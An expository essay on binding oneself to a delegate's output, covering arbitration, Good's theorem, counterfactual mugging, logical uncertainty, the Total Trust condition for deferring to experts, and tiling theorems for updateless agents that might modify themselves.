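# Committing in advance to act on another computation's output

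## What it means to be bound by an output not yet seen

In decision theory and game theory, an agent can hand a choice to a program, an adviser or a later version of itself, and bind itself to act on the answer before knowing it. Examples include an arbitration clause in a contract and a trading program that an investor leaves running overnight with authority to buy and sell. The agent is called the *principal*, and the computation whose output it will act on is called the *delegate*.

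The principal picks a delegate while still uncertain of its output. The delegate then runs, and the principal acts on the output by a rule it fixed at the start, such as "pay whatever sum the arbitrator names". Most problems arise at this last step, because by then the principal can usually see the output and may not like it. If it can still decide whether to follow the output after seeing it, it has kept an *override* and is not bound.

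Someone who takes advice can always override it. A patient who asks a doctor's opinion weighs it with everything else they know and does what seems best on balance. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished authority from advice in much the same way. In a passage quoted in Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, he wrote that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others", because it is also meant to replace the reasons it rests on. Raz called such reasons pre-emptive, and McMyler explains that, on this view, authorities settle practical questions for people by supplying them. Raz was asking what people ought to do, whereas a commitment concerns what the principal has arranged to happen, but a commitment has the same structure because the output settles what to do once it arrives.

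A commitment to a delegate also differs from following a simple rule, such as "sell if the price drops below 50". The investor with that rule does not know the price, but can write out in advance what the rule requires at every price. A rule of this kind, which fixes an action for every possible input, is a *policy*. A delegate carries out a policy too, only the principal cannot read it off. The owner of a chess program may have every line of its code and still have no idea what it will play in a given position. The principal therefore has to choose by what it believes about the delegate in general. (One exact version of the belief it needs is Total Trust: expecting the delegate's choices to be at least as good as any fixed choice, in every decision problem.)

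### Two firms and an arbitrator

*Role of Arbitrators* (Malhotra, 1975) quotes *Halsbury's Laws of England*, which defines arbitration as the referral of a dispute between at least two parties to someone other than a court, who hears both sides and decides in a judicial manner. Suppose two firms dispute 100. Each has an even chance of winning in court, and a lawsuit would cost each firm 20. An arbitrator who charges nothing would award the whole 100 to either firm with equal probability.

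If both firms bind themselves to the ruling, each expects 50. But if either can ignore a ruling it dislikes, the loser will sue, because it gets 0 under the ruling and expects 50 − 20 = 30 from a lawsuit. The firms then always end up in court and expect 30 each, the same as if there were no arbitrator.

The numbers depend on the ruling being all-or-nothing. If it instead left each firm at least 30, both would comply without being bound, since neither could expect more from a court. Under the all-or-nothing ruling, the losing firm will sue if it puts its chance of winning above one in five, even if it takes the ruling as bad news about its legal case.

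What if only one firm keeps an override? Firm A then collects 100 when the ruling favours it and sues when it does not, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. Firm B gets nothing when it loses the ruling and expects 30 when it wins, because A drags it to court, so B expects 15. The four cases look like this, with A's expectation first:

| | B binds itself | B keeps an override |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 50, 50 | 15, 65 |
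| **A keeps an override** | 65, 15 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A expects more with an override than without one (65 rather than 50 if B has no override, 30 rather than 15 if B has one). The same is true for B. But both firms are better off if neither has an override. Something outside the firms, normally a court that enforces awards, has to remove the option to override, because good intentions will not get them to 50 each.

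### Good's theorem

Keeping an override seems to have no downside, and a well-known theorem supports keeping it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected utility. Such an agent assigns probabilities to what it does not know, revises them on new evidence by the rules of conditional probability, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why probabilities based on more evidence should be better guides than probabilities based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook.

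The proof is short. Let $P(H_i)$ be the agent's probability for hypothesis $H_i$, let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and let the observation have possible results $E_1, \dots, E_t$. Define

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

which is what act $j$ contributes to expected utility in the cases where the result is $E_k$. An agent that does not look has to use one act for every result, so the best it can expect is $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. An agent that looks can use the best act for each result separately and expects $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. The two are equal when a single act is best whatever the result, in which case looking was pointless but harmless.

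*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, gives the example of a bettor who can stake $1 on a horse called Red Rum to win $1, and may first listen to a free tip. Suppose the bettor gives the horse an even chance, so the bet has an expected value of zero. Suppose the tipster is as likely to forecast a win as a loss, and the horse's chance is 0.8 after a favourable forecast and 0.2 after an unfavourable one. A bettor who listens will bet only on a favourable forecast, and expects to gain 0.5 × ($0.80 − $0.20) = $0.30. If the tipster knows nothing and the chance stays at 0.5 either way, listening gains the bettor nothing but does no harm.

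All this assumes that the agent can get the information without spending money or time or losing opportunities, and that looking does not affect the events on which the payoffs depend. The agent must maximize expected utility and update its beliefs in the standard way, and the observation must identify exactly one of a set of answers that do not overlap. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists further conditions. Probabilities must behave properly over infinite sets of possibilities, the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states that determine their payoffs, and the agent must be dynamically consistent, which means that it will later carry out the plan it earlier thought best.

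If all of Good's assumptions hold, a commitment adds nothing. Ahmed and Salow make the comparison exact with a principle they call Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. The agent need never learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to place a bet one way if a coin contains some metal and the other way if not, without ever finding out what the coin was made of. The argument for the principle is almost trivial. Doing the same thing whatever the answer counts as one way of depending on it, so the dependent acts include all the original options, and the best dependent act cannot be worse than the best original one. Under Good's assumptions, looking and then choosing leads to the same result as picking the best dependent act in advance, so a principal can simply look instead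 of committing.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a clear, if contrived, case in which a delegate can do well with a fact that would mislead its principal. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can place the hand only to within one position either side. Before looking, the observer may buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1. Suppose the hand is at 52. A glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 open, two of which are odd, so the observer now thinks odd is twice as likely as even, buys the odd bet and loses 60 cents. Looking leads the observer to buy the losing bet at every other position too, so someone who foresees this should not look. But a machine with a sharper sensor, told in advance to buy whichever bet matches the hand, would make 40 cents every time. The case relies on the disputed claim that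 people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received.

### Three reasons to commit anyway

The more ordinary reasons for committing each correspond to one of Good's assumptions failing.

Other people respond to the commitment. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing, in 1971, that people can end up worse off when others respond to someone acquiring information. Keeping an override can have a similar effect. If firm B's conduct were fixed, A would gain 15 by keeping its override (65 instead of 50). But B can see that A has kept it, so B will keep its own, and A ends up with 30. Good's proof compares what an agent expects with and without observing the world, and it leaves out any response to the agent's choice to observe.

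To use an override well, a principal has to evaluate the output, which can mean redoing much of the work it delegated. On its own, that wasted effort is a reason not to check, and a principal can decline to check without binding itself. It becomes a reason for binding mainly when the principal expects to be drawn into checking anyway, or when deciding case by case whether to check would itself take too much effort.

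The principal's later self will want something different. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that many people make and that expected utility theory forbids. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people prefer $5 million on the numbers 2 to 11 to $1 million on the numbers 1 to 11. If $1 million on every number from 12 to 100 is added to both options, most people switch to the second, which now pays $1 million for certain. Suppose someone with these preferences learns, before choosing, that the number is 11 or lower. The added prize can no longer be won, so the choice is the same with or without it, and the person must give up one of the original preferences. If the person would now gamble on the $5 million, then the earlier self, who wanted the sure million, had good reason to fix the choice before the news came. Whether such preferences are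 rational is disputed, but a principal who has them, or expects to, still faces this conflict.

### Choosing before the information arrives

Preferences do not have to be unusual for an earlier and a later self to disagree. In *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment due to Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for 10 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you 100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. (Nesov had the coin the other way round and used $100 and $10,000.)

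Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45, and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs 10 and brings in nothing. An agent that knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit a larger sum if it refused, and would then pay on heads out of self-interest. Nesov ruled this out by having the predictor appear only after the toss, so the agent can get the higher expected value only by being the kind of agent that pays without a contract. An *updateless* agent does pay, because it chooses a policy by its expected value before some information arrives and keeps to it afterwards.

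The objection is that paying is irrational, because the coin has landed and the 100 belongs to a course of events that did not happen. One commenter on Nesov's post replied that if the coin had landed tails, and the predictor had told you that you would have received the money if you were someone who pays, you would wish you were. I doubt intuition alone can settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the choice should depend on the probabilities from before the toss or after it.

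Another commenter worried that a second predictor might exist that rewards people who would refuse the first. You can still compare policies by expected value, but the calculation has to include both predictors. If you meet the second predictor with probability $p$ and the first otherwise, and the second also pays 100, the paying policy is worth $45(1-p)$ and the refusing policy $100p$, so paying is better as long as $p$ is below 9/29, or about 0.31. How good your chosen policy is therefore depends on how accurate your beliefs are about the situations you might face.

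### Uncertainty about computations

Before a coin is tossed, an agent can write down what it will do on heads and on tails. A delegate's output is a different kind of unknown, because the computation is fully specified but nobody has run it. Uncertainty about such an output is called *logical uncertainty*. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, uses the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, a googol being 10 to the power 100. Logic settles the answer, not chance, but someone who has not computed the digit would reasonably give "odd" a probability of 0.5. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. One systematic way to assign such probabilities is the method of Garrabrant (2016), which is modelled on a stock market where each mathematical sentence is a share that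 pays $1 if true.

A principal can have its delegate's code and input and still not know the output if it has not run the code. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent would already know which move a chess program was going to play, so for it there would be no distinction between a delegate and a simple rule.

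Counterfactual mugging can also use a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose you are asked to pay 10 if the digit is even, and you receive 100 if it is odd, but only if you would have paid on even. Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 45. But you can compute the digit yourself, and once you find that it is even, an odd result looks impossible, whereas a coin could have landed the other way. The 2012 forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* draws the awkward conclusion that consistency seems to force an agent to keep its original probabilities about mathematics forever, and to go on paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2+2=4. A commenter doubted that the game is well defined, because the predictor has to work out what you would do if the digit were different, and it is hard to say what that means.

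In practice, an agent's early self cannot list what to do for everything its later self might prove, because the later self will know mathematics that the early one has not thought of. The early self can only choose a program and leave the details to it. So an agent that wants to be updateless about logical facts has to bind itself to the output of a program it does not fully understand.

### Two games

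Two standard games show what happens when other players can see such commitments and respond. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma* each player either cooperates or defects:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so two players who each choose their best reply get 1 each, when both would have got 3 by cooperating. The two firms deciding whether to keep an override were playing this game with different payoffs. Committing to cooperate no matter what doesn't help a player, because the other will defect and leave them with 0. A commitment that depends on the other player's commitment could help. For instance, each player might submit a program that reads the other's program before it acts. A pair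 of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by replacing only their own.

In *Chicken*, two drivers head straight at each other, and each either swerves or goes straight:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, each driver's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel straight ahead, the other can swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0. The other therefore swerves, and the first driver gets 5 instead of the 4 each would get if both swerved. If both lock their wheels, both get 0. A driver who waits to see what the other does and then responds sensibly never crashes. But an opponent who knows this can lock the wheel and count on that driver to swerve, which leaves the careful driver with 1 instead of 4.

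## When a delegate can be expected to decide better

Suppose there are no rivals, and the principal and the delegate want exactly the same thing and differ only in what they believe. What must the principal believe about the delegate before it can sensibly hand over a decision?

### Reflection, and experts who doubt themselves

The usual answer in philosophy is a *reflection principle*: you defer to an expert if you would adopt the expert's probabilities on learning what they are. Write $P$ for the principal's probabilities and $P_D$ for the delegate's, which the principal does not know. The principal reflects the delegate if, for every set of probabilities $\rho$ that the delegate might turn out to have,

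$$P(\,\cdot \mid P_D = \rho) = \rho.$$

If a principal that reflects the weather service hears that rain has a 70% chance, it will also give rain a 70% chance. It can safely let the weather service decide for it, because it would pick the same option itself after hearing the forecast, whatever the forecast was.

The principle fails when an expert is unsure that it is the expert. Suppose a hospital wants to follow the better diagnostician of two doctors but does not know which one that is. One doctor is 80% sure that she is the better one. If the hospital assumes that she is, it is certain of this under that assumption. But to reflect her it would have to adopt all her probabilities, including the 80%, and it cannot do both. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert *modest* if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. A principal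 cannot reflect an expert that it thinks might be modest. That excludes many sensible delegates, such as a careful doctor, or a program that cannot work out exactly what its own probabilities are.

A popular repair is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. The hospital can do this, because the doctor would be certain that she is the better diagnostician once she learned it. But the repaired principle is much too weak, as Dorst and colleagues show with an "anti-expert", such as a rain forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.2 if it is going to rain and 0.8 if it is going to stay dry. The principal gives rain a probability of 0.5. On learning the forecast, the principal would know the weather for certain, and so would the forecaster on learning which forecast was its own. They would then agree, which is all that the repaired principle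 requires. But if the forecaster has to bet 1 at even odds on rain or on dry weather, it picks the losing side every time. A principal who always bets on rain expects to break even, while one who lets this forecaster choose is certain to lose 1.

It is worse if the forecaster is the principal's own later self. Suppose the principal gives rain a probability of 0.5. A bookmaker can first sell the principal a ticket for 0.1 that pays 2 if it rains, which looks like a bargain. Later the bookmaker offers an even bet of 2 that it will stay dry. If rain is coming, the later self thinks dry weather likely, takes the bet and loses 2, which cancels the ticket's prize. If it will stay dry, the later self thinks rain likely and refuses the bet, and the ticket pays nothing. The principal loses 0.1 in both cases. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookmaker can find such a pair of offers whenever there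 is some decision that the earlier self would rather not leave to the later one.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions and work back to beliefs. They count a principal as deferring to a delegate if, for any finite set of options, it expects the delegate's choice to be at least as good as any one option fixed in advance. The delegate chooses by its own probabilities but with the principal's payoffs. The belief that goes with this is *Total Trust*. Let $X$ be any uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the principal's expectation and $\mathbb{E}_D$ for the delegate's. The principal totally trusts the delegate if, for every $X$ and every number $t$,

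$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \mathbb{E}_D[X] \ge t] \ge t.$$

Given that the delegate expects $X$ to be at least $t$, the principal also expects it to be at least $t$. Applying this condition to $-X$ shows that the same holds for "at most $t$". Dorst and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible states of the world, a principal totally trusts a delegate if and only if it would let the delegate choose in every decision problem.

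Unlike reflection, this allows for modest experts. Suppose two states are equally likely and a delegate gives the true state probability 0.9 if it is the first and 0.8 if it is the second. The principal cannot reflect this delegate, because learning that the delegate gives the first state 0.9 would make the principal certain of that state, rather than 0.9 confident. But the delegate is always closer to the truth than the principal's 0.5, so the principal should be willing to let it decide.

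The condition has to cover every quantity, not only the probabilities of events. Kevin Dorst had earlier proposed a version for probabilities, including conditional ones, and conjectured that it was enough, but a counterexample shows that it isn't. The counterexample has three states, to which the principal gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the state. The principal expects to lose 0.26. The delegate might have any of three sets of probabilities, under which it expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, so it will accept the gamble in every case. The principal would rather refuse, even though it follows the delegate on every question of probability.

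A principal that would delegate every decision must have Total Trust in the delegate. Suppose that Total Trust fails. Then there is some quantity $X$ from which the principal expects only $a$, less than $t$, in the cases where the delegate expects at least $t$. Now suppose the delegate must choose between $X$ and a fixed sum $s$, where $s$ is just below $t$ but above both $a$ and any estimate lower than $t$ that the delegate might have. The delegate will take $X$ exactly when it expects at least $t$ from it. The principal expects only $a$ from $X$ in those cases, so it would rather take $s$ every time and would not delegate this decision.

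For the other direction, suppose that the principal would rather fix some option than let the delegate choose. A fixed option's *lead* is the amount by which it beats the delegate's actual choice, so the principal expects some option to have a positive lead. If the principal totally trusts the delegate, the delegate must sometimes expect a positive lead too, because a principal who knew that the delegate's estimate was zero or less would also have to estimate zero or less. (A delegate can expect a fixed option to beat its own choice only if it is unsure of its own probabilities, and therefore of what it will choose.) Across all the options and all the probabilities that the delegate might have, there is a largest lead that it ever expects. Whenever the delegate expects this lead from an option, it must choose that option, since an option it liked better would have a larger expected lead.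 The option that the delegate chooses always has a lead of exactly zero. Given that one of these cases holds, the principal therefore expects a lead of zero while the delegate expects a positive one, which violates Total Trust. Ties between options need extra care, which Dorst and colleagues leave to an appendix.

Some delegates cannot earn Total Trust from anyone, even though they look reliable. Suppose there are three states, and the delegate always thinks the true one likeliest:

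| True state | Delegate's probability for state 1 | For state 2 | For state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| **2** | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 |
| **3** | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

Suppose a gamble pays 5 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and −10 in state 3. The delegate expects it to pay −0.25 in state 1, 0.125 in state 2 and −4 in state 3, so it accepts only in state 2, where the gamble loses 1. If its probabilities in state 2 were 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16 instead, it would decline the gamble in every state, and a principal who thought the three states equally likely could trust it totally. In general, total trust requires each opinion the delegate might have to be an average of what it would think on learning that this opinion was its own and the other opinions it thinks it might have. The principal's own opinion must be an average of all the opinions the delegate might have. A delegate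 that is usually right can therefore fail to meet these conditions if its doubts about itself favor the wrong alternatives.

### A forecaster who says 0.8

Trust on every topic is a lot to ask. Most people would let the weather service decide whether they take an umbrella, but not whether they change jobs. The forum post *Local Trust* applies the condition to a single topic and shows that a principal can then trust an expert without reflecting her, even if the expert has no doubts about herself. It describes a forecaster whose 75% forecasts of rain come true 70% of the time. Here is a variant with different numbers, in which the principal believes the following about its forecaster:

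| Forecast of rain | How often she gives it | Principal's probability of rain after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2 | 1 |
| **0.8** | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **0.05** | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Before learning anything about the forecast, the principal assigns rain a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. If it learns only that the forecast is at least 0.8, its probability of rain becomes (0.2 + 0.28)/0.6 = 0.8, so it trusts the forecaster about rain. But if it learns that the forecast is exactly 0.8, its probability of rain becomes 0.7.

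Now suppose a bet costs 0.75 and pays 1 if it rains. When the forecaster says 0.8 she buys it, and a principal who knows her forecast expects to lose 0.05. But before the forecast arrives, the principal should prefer to let her decide. She buys on forecasts of 1 and 0.8, which is worth 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.03, while the principal on its own would refuse the bet and get 0. The principal would do best if it could hear the forecast and buy only when the forecast is 1, which is worth 0.05.

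At any other price, too, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting her decide as by deciding without her. But it does not trust her on everything. Suppose a bet at the same price is called off unless her forecast is 0.8. She knows her own forecast, so she accepts the bet whenever it goes ahead, and the principal expects to lose. To trust her with that bet as well, the principal would have to assign a probability of 0.8 whenever she does. This is why Total Trust on every topic amounts to reflection if the expert has no self-doubt. Dorst and colleagues proved that delegating decisions on a topic requires trust on that topic. They conjectured that such trust is always enough, but the question was still open in 2021.

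Total Trust can also be understood in terms of accuracy, and the forecaster example shows how accuracy relates to the value of delegating. A probability can be scored by the square of its distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, so that lower scores are better. The principal's 0.5 always scores 0.25, while the forecaster's expected score is 0.107. If the price of the bet is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the principal gains an average of 0.0715 per bet by delegating instead of relying on its own 0.5, which is exactly half the difference between the scores. Squared error in effect measures how much a probability costs someone who uses it to bet at a price drawn this way, and other distributions of prices give other measures of accuracy.

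Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts a delegate about a quantity if and only if it expects the delegate's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if everybody expects their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular number. Doing better on one such measure isn't enough. In one of their examples, a principal expects the delegate to have a better squared-error score on every event and still doesn't trust it. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves the result for all quantities at once, using a measure devised by Jason Konek. Konek's measure adds up the losing gambles that someone would accept and the winning gambles that they would refuse, weighted by how much each loses or wins. Since this measure defines accuracy in terms of choices about gambles, it's less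 surprising that the more accurate party is the one to leave decisions to.

### What is left of trust once the recommendation arrives

How far the principal still trusts the expert depends on how much it gets to see. Suppose it hears only the word "buy" for the 0.75 bet, and not the forecast. The forecast could then be 1 or 0.8, and the principal gives rain a probability of 0.8, so it expects to gain 0.05 by following her recommendation. In any choice between two options, a recommendation reveals only that the expert expects at least as much from one as from the other. A principal who trusts her and sees nothing else will agree, so it has no reason to override the recommendation.

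With three options, the principal may have reason to reject the recommendation after hearing it. Suppose the forecaster can also choose a package of ten bets at 0.9 each. If her forecast is 1, she prefers the package, because she expects to gain 1 from it and only 0.25 from the single bet. If her forecast is 0.8, she prefers the single bet, because she expects to lose 1 on the package. Her recommendation to buy one bet therefore reveals that her forecast is 0.8, and the principal, who then expects to lose 0.05 on that bet, would rather buy nothing. It was still right to leave the choice to her beforehand, because the principal had a 0.2 chance of gaining 1 and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.05, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.18.

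Experts can also be underconfident. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that always gives rain a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal starts at 0.5, but would be certain of rain on learning that the agent's probability was 0.6, and certain of dry weather on learning that it was 0.4. Delegating any bet on rain is at least as good for the principal as deciding in ignorance. But if a bet that pays 1 when it rains costs 0.9, the agent will always refuse it, even when a principal who had seen the agent's probability of 0.6 would want to buy it.

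Good's theorem implies that the principal should look at the forecast before acting if looking is free and nobody responds to it. But the option to override adds little if the delegate is nearly right. With the 0.8 forecaster, it helps only at prices between 0.7 and 0.8. It adds 0.02 at a price of 0.75 and an average of 0.002 over all prices from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.0715 that the principal gains by delegating. If the effort of hearing and interpreting each forecast reduces the payoff by more than 0.002, the principal does better to bind itself and not listen.

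The value of an override also depends on the principal being right about the forecaster's mistakes. If it really does rain on 80% of the days when she says 0.8, then a principal who corrects her to 0.7 and refuses the bet loses 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, the same amount it hoped to gain. The same issue is central to a dispute that Lange (2025) discusses in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, about how users should treat AI systems that are more reliable than they are. According to what Lange calls the track-record argument, users should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict, because mixing the two makes the result less accurate. Lange argues that users should instead treat the output as one reason among others. They should hold back from deferring if the question falls outside the system's tested domain, if the system shows recurring errors, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if they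 have evidence the system probably did not consider. These conditions are sensible because each is a reason to think that the user knows something about the system's errors. Without such knowledge, weighing the output against one's own hunches will more often than not make the answer less accurate.

All of this assumes that the delegate wants what the principal wants. Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent that might not, and that is certain of its own beliefs and values. They prove that a principal will delegate every decision to this agent only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that the principal would have after learning the agent's beliefs and values. That leaves almost no room for different aims. The condition can be much looser if the principal delegates only some kinds of decision, as people do with financial advisers who charge fees that their clients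 would rather not pay.

### Trust as leaving the delegate alone

If the delegate is the principal's own later self, or a program the principal can edit, the principal can also change the delegate before handing over the decision. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls the agent that could make such a change the *trustor* and the agent it could change the *trustee*. They are often the same agent at two different times. The trustor trusts the trustee if there is no modification in some given set that it would prefer to make. A principal that trusts its later self in this sense doesn't need to bind it, because the later self will do what the principal wants anyway.

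Agents that maximize expected utility in the ordinary way often fail this test. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads, though before the flip it would have gladly changed itself into an agent that pays. Demski and colleagues ask whether updateless agents do better. They say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. They hope eventually to show that an AI system able to edit its own code would keep its safeguards, but their theorems are about abstract agents.

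Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009. Let $\pi^*$ be the agent's policy, which gives an action for each observation $o$ from the set $A_o$ of actions available there, and let $u$ be its utility. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a \in A_o} \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a].$$

The expression $\arg\max$ stands for the action with the highest expected utility. The expectation uses the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything, which is why the agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

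Choosing one action at a time can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. It knows these rules throughout. Let $q$ be its probability that it presses green on the other occasion, and suppose that its choice now tells it nothing about that one. Green is then worth $10q$ and red $5(1-q)$, so if $q$ is below one third the agent presses red. It can do so both times and end up with $5, although it could have had $10. (If the two occasions looked identical, the agent would be making a single choice for both and would press green.)

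In 2010 Dai fixed this by choosing the whole policy at once, a version now called UDT 1.1:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi^* = \pi].$$

There are four policies for the two buttons, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent picks green both times.

### The tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues study whether such an agent would modify itself by adding actions that force it to behave in a certain way on other occasions. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For instance, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. The *effective policy* is a policy with no modifications in it that describes what the agent does once all its modifications have taken effect.

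The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only *Policy Fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Expected utility can therefore depend on what the agent does, but not on how it came to do it. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the agent could choose the corresponding effective policy directly and have the same expected utility.

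Policy Fairness is a reasonable starting point, but it is false in some situations. A rival might be able to inspect the robot's circuits but not predict its choices. Such a rival would respond to real rewiring and ignore a pretence, so the robot could gain by rewiring itself. A modification might also save the agent from having to work out its action again. The assumption sets aside both of these reasons for binding oneself.

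Demski and colleagues are themselves dissatisfied with the theorem, for another reason. UDT 1.1 settles every action in one calculation at the start and the later self only carries out its part, so there is no second decision for the earlier self to trust. The result therefore does not meet what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle* in 2013, under which a theory of trust has to allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do. Such a trustor has to rely on more abstract knowledge, such as how the trustee makes decisions, as the owner of a chess program does. UDT 1.1 avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the early self can do all the thinking, which is not feasible for a capable agent in a complicated world.

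UDT 1.0 looks more promising, because it chooses each action while uncertain about its other choices. But its failure with the buttons gives it a reason to modify itself. An agent that expects to press red next time would gladly force itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy $\pi^*$. Then for every observation $o$,

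$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi(o)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi^*(o)],$$

where the right-hand side refers to the specific action that the agent actually takes. If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers that action by itself. With $q$ below one third, the buttons violate this, since pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse each time.

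UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold. Suppose it did prefer one at some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective policy gives at that observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. That action involves no self-modification, so the agent could not have strictly preferred to modify itself.

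The theorem comes very close to assuming its conclusion, because the agent's trust in its later choices follows from the premise that its choices fit together well. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this and call the premise "bold and unjustifiable".

### A delegate it cannot predict

In their third theorem, the agent reasons about how its later self decides. They limit each modification to forcing one action on one other occasion, and that action cannot be another modification. They also adapt the fairness assumption to single actions, so that forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to force it when the later self would have taken it anyway. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0 but need not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend.

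Two further assumptions concern how good the later choice will be. Under *Action Coordination*, the agent is certain that the later action which looks best by itself is also the later action in the best combination of an earlier and a later one. This excludes the buttons again, though it does so through what the agent believes about its decision rule. The other assumption is *Faith in Joint Argmax*. Leaving out the earlier action for simplicity, and writing $a'$ for the later one, the idea is that

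$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a' \text{ is whatever maximizes expected utility}] \ge \max_b \mathbb{E}[u \mid a' = b].$$

The agent has to expect at least as much from "whatever my calculation picks" as it would from the best specific action.

The proof from these assumptions is short. Forcing a later action is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that that combination is worth no more than acting well now and doing later whatever the joint calculation picks. Action Coordination implies that the later self will pick the same action by considering its own action alone. The agent already knows that its later self will choose this way, so acting well now and leaving the later self alone is worth at least as much as forcing the later action.

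This agent trusts a later self whose actions it cannot predict, because it knows how that self will choose. That is much nearer to the Vingean principle. But this trust depends heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax, as an example shows. Suppose the later self will open one of two boxes, and that by the agent's prior the left box is worth 10 and the right box 4. The agent has not worked out how its own estimates compare, and thinks its calculation is equally likely to favour either box. It may expect only 7 from "the box my calculation favours", while it expects 10 from "the left box". So it will force its later self to open the left box, even though the later self would have opened that box anyway.

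An agent that is uncertain about the outputs of its own calculations could easily be confused in this way, though a perfect reasoner could not. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out the confusion by requiring the agent to value the choice as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. So this version is less circular than the one with Policy Coordination, but it still assumes most of what an agent with limited computing power would need to find out.

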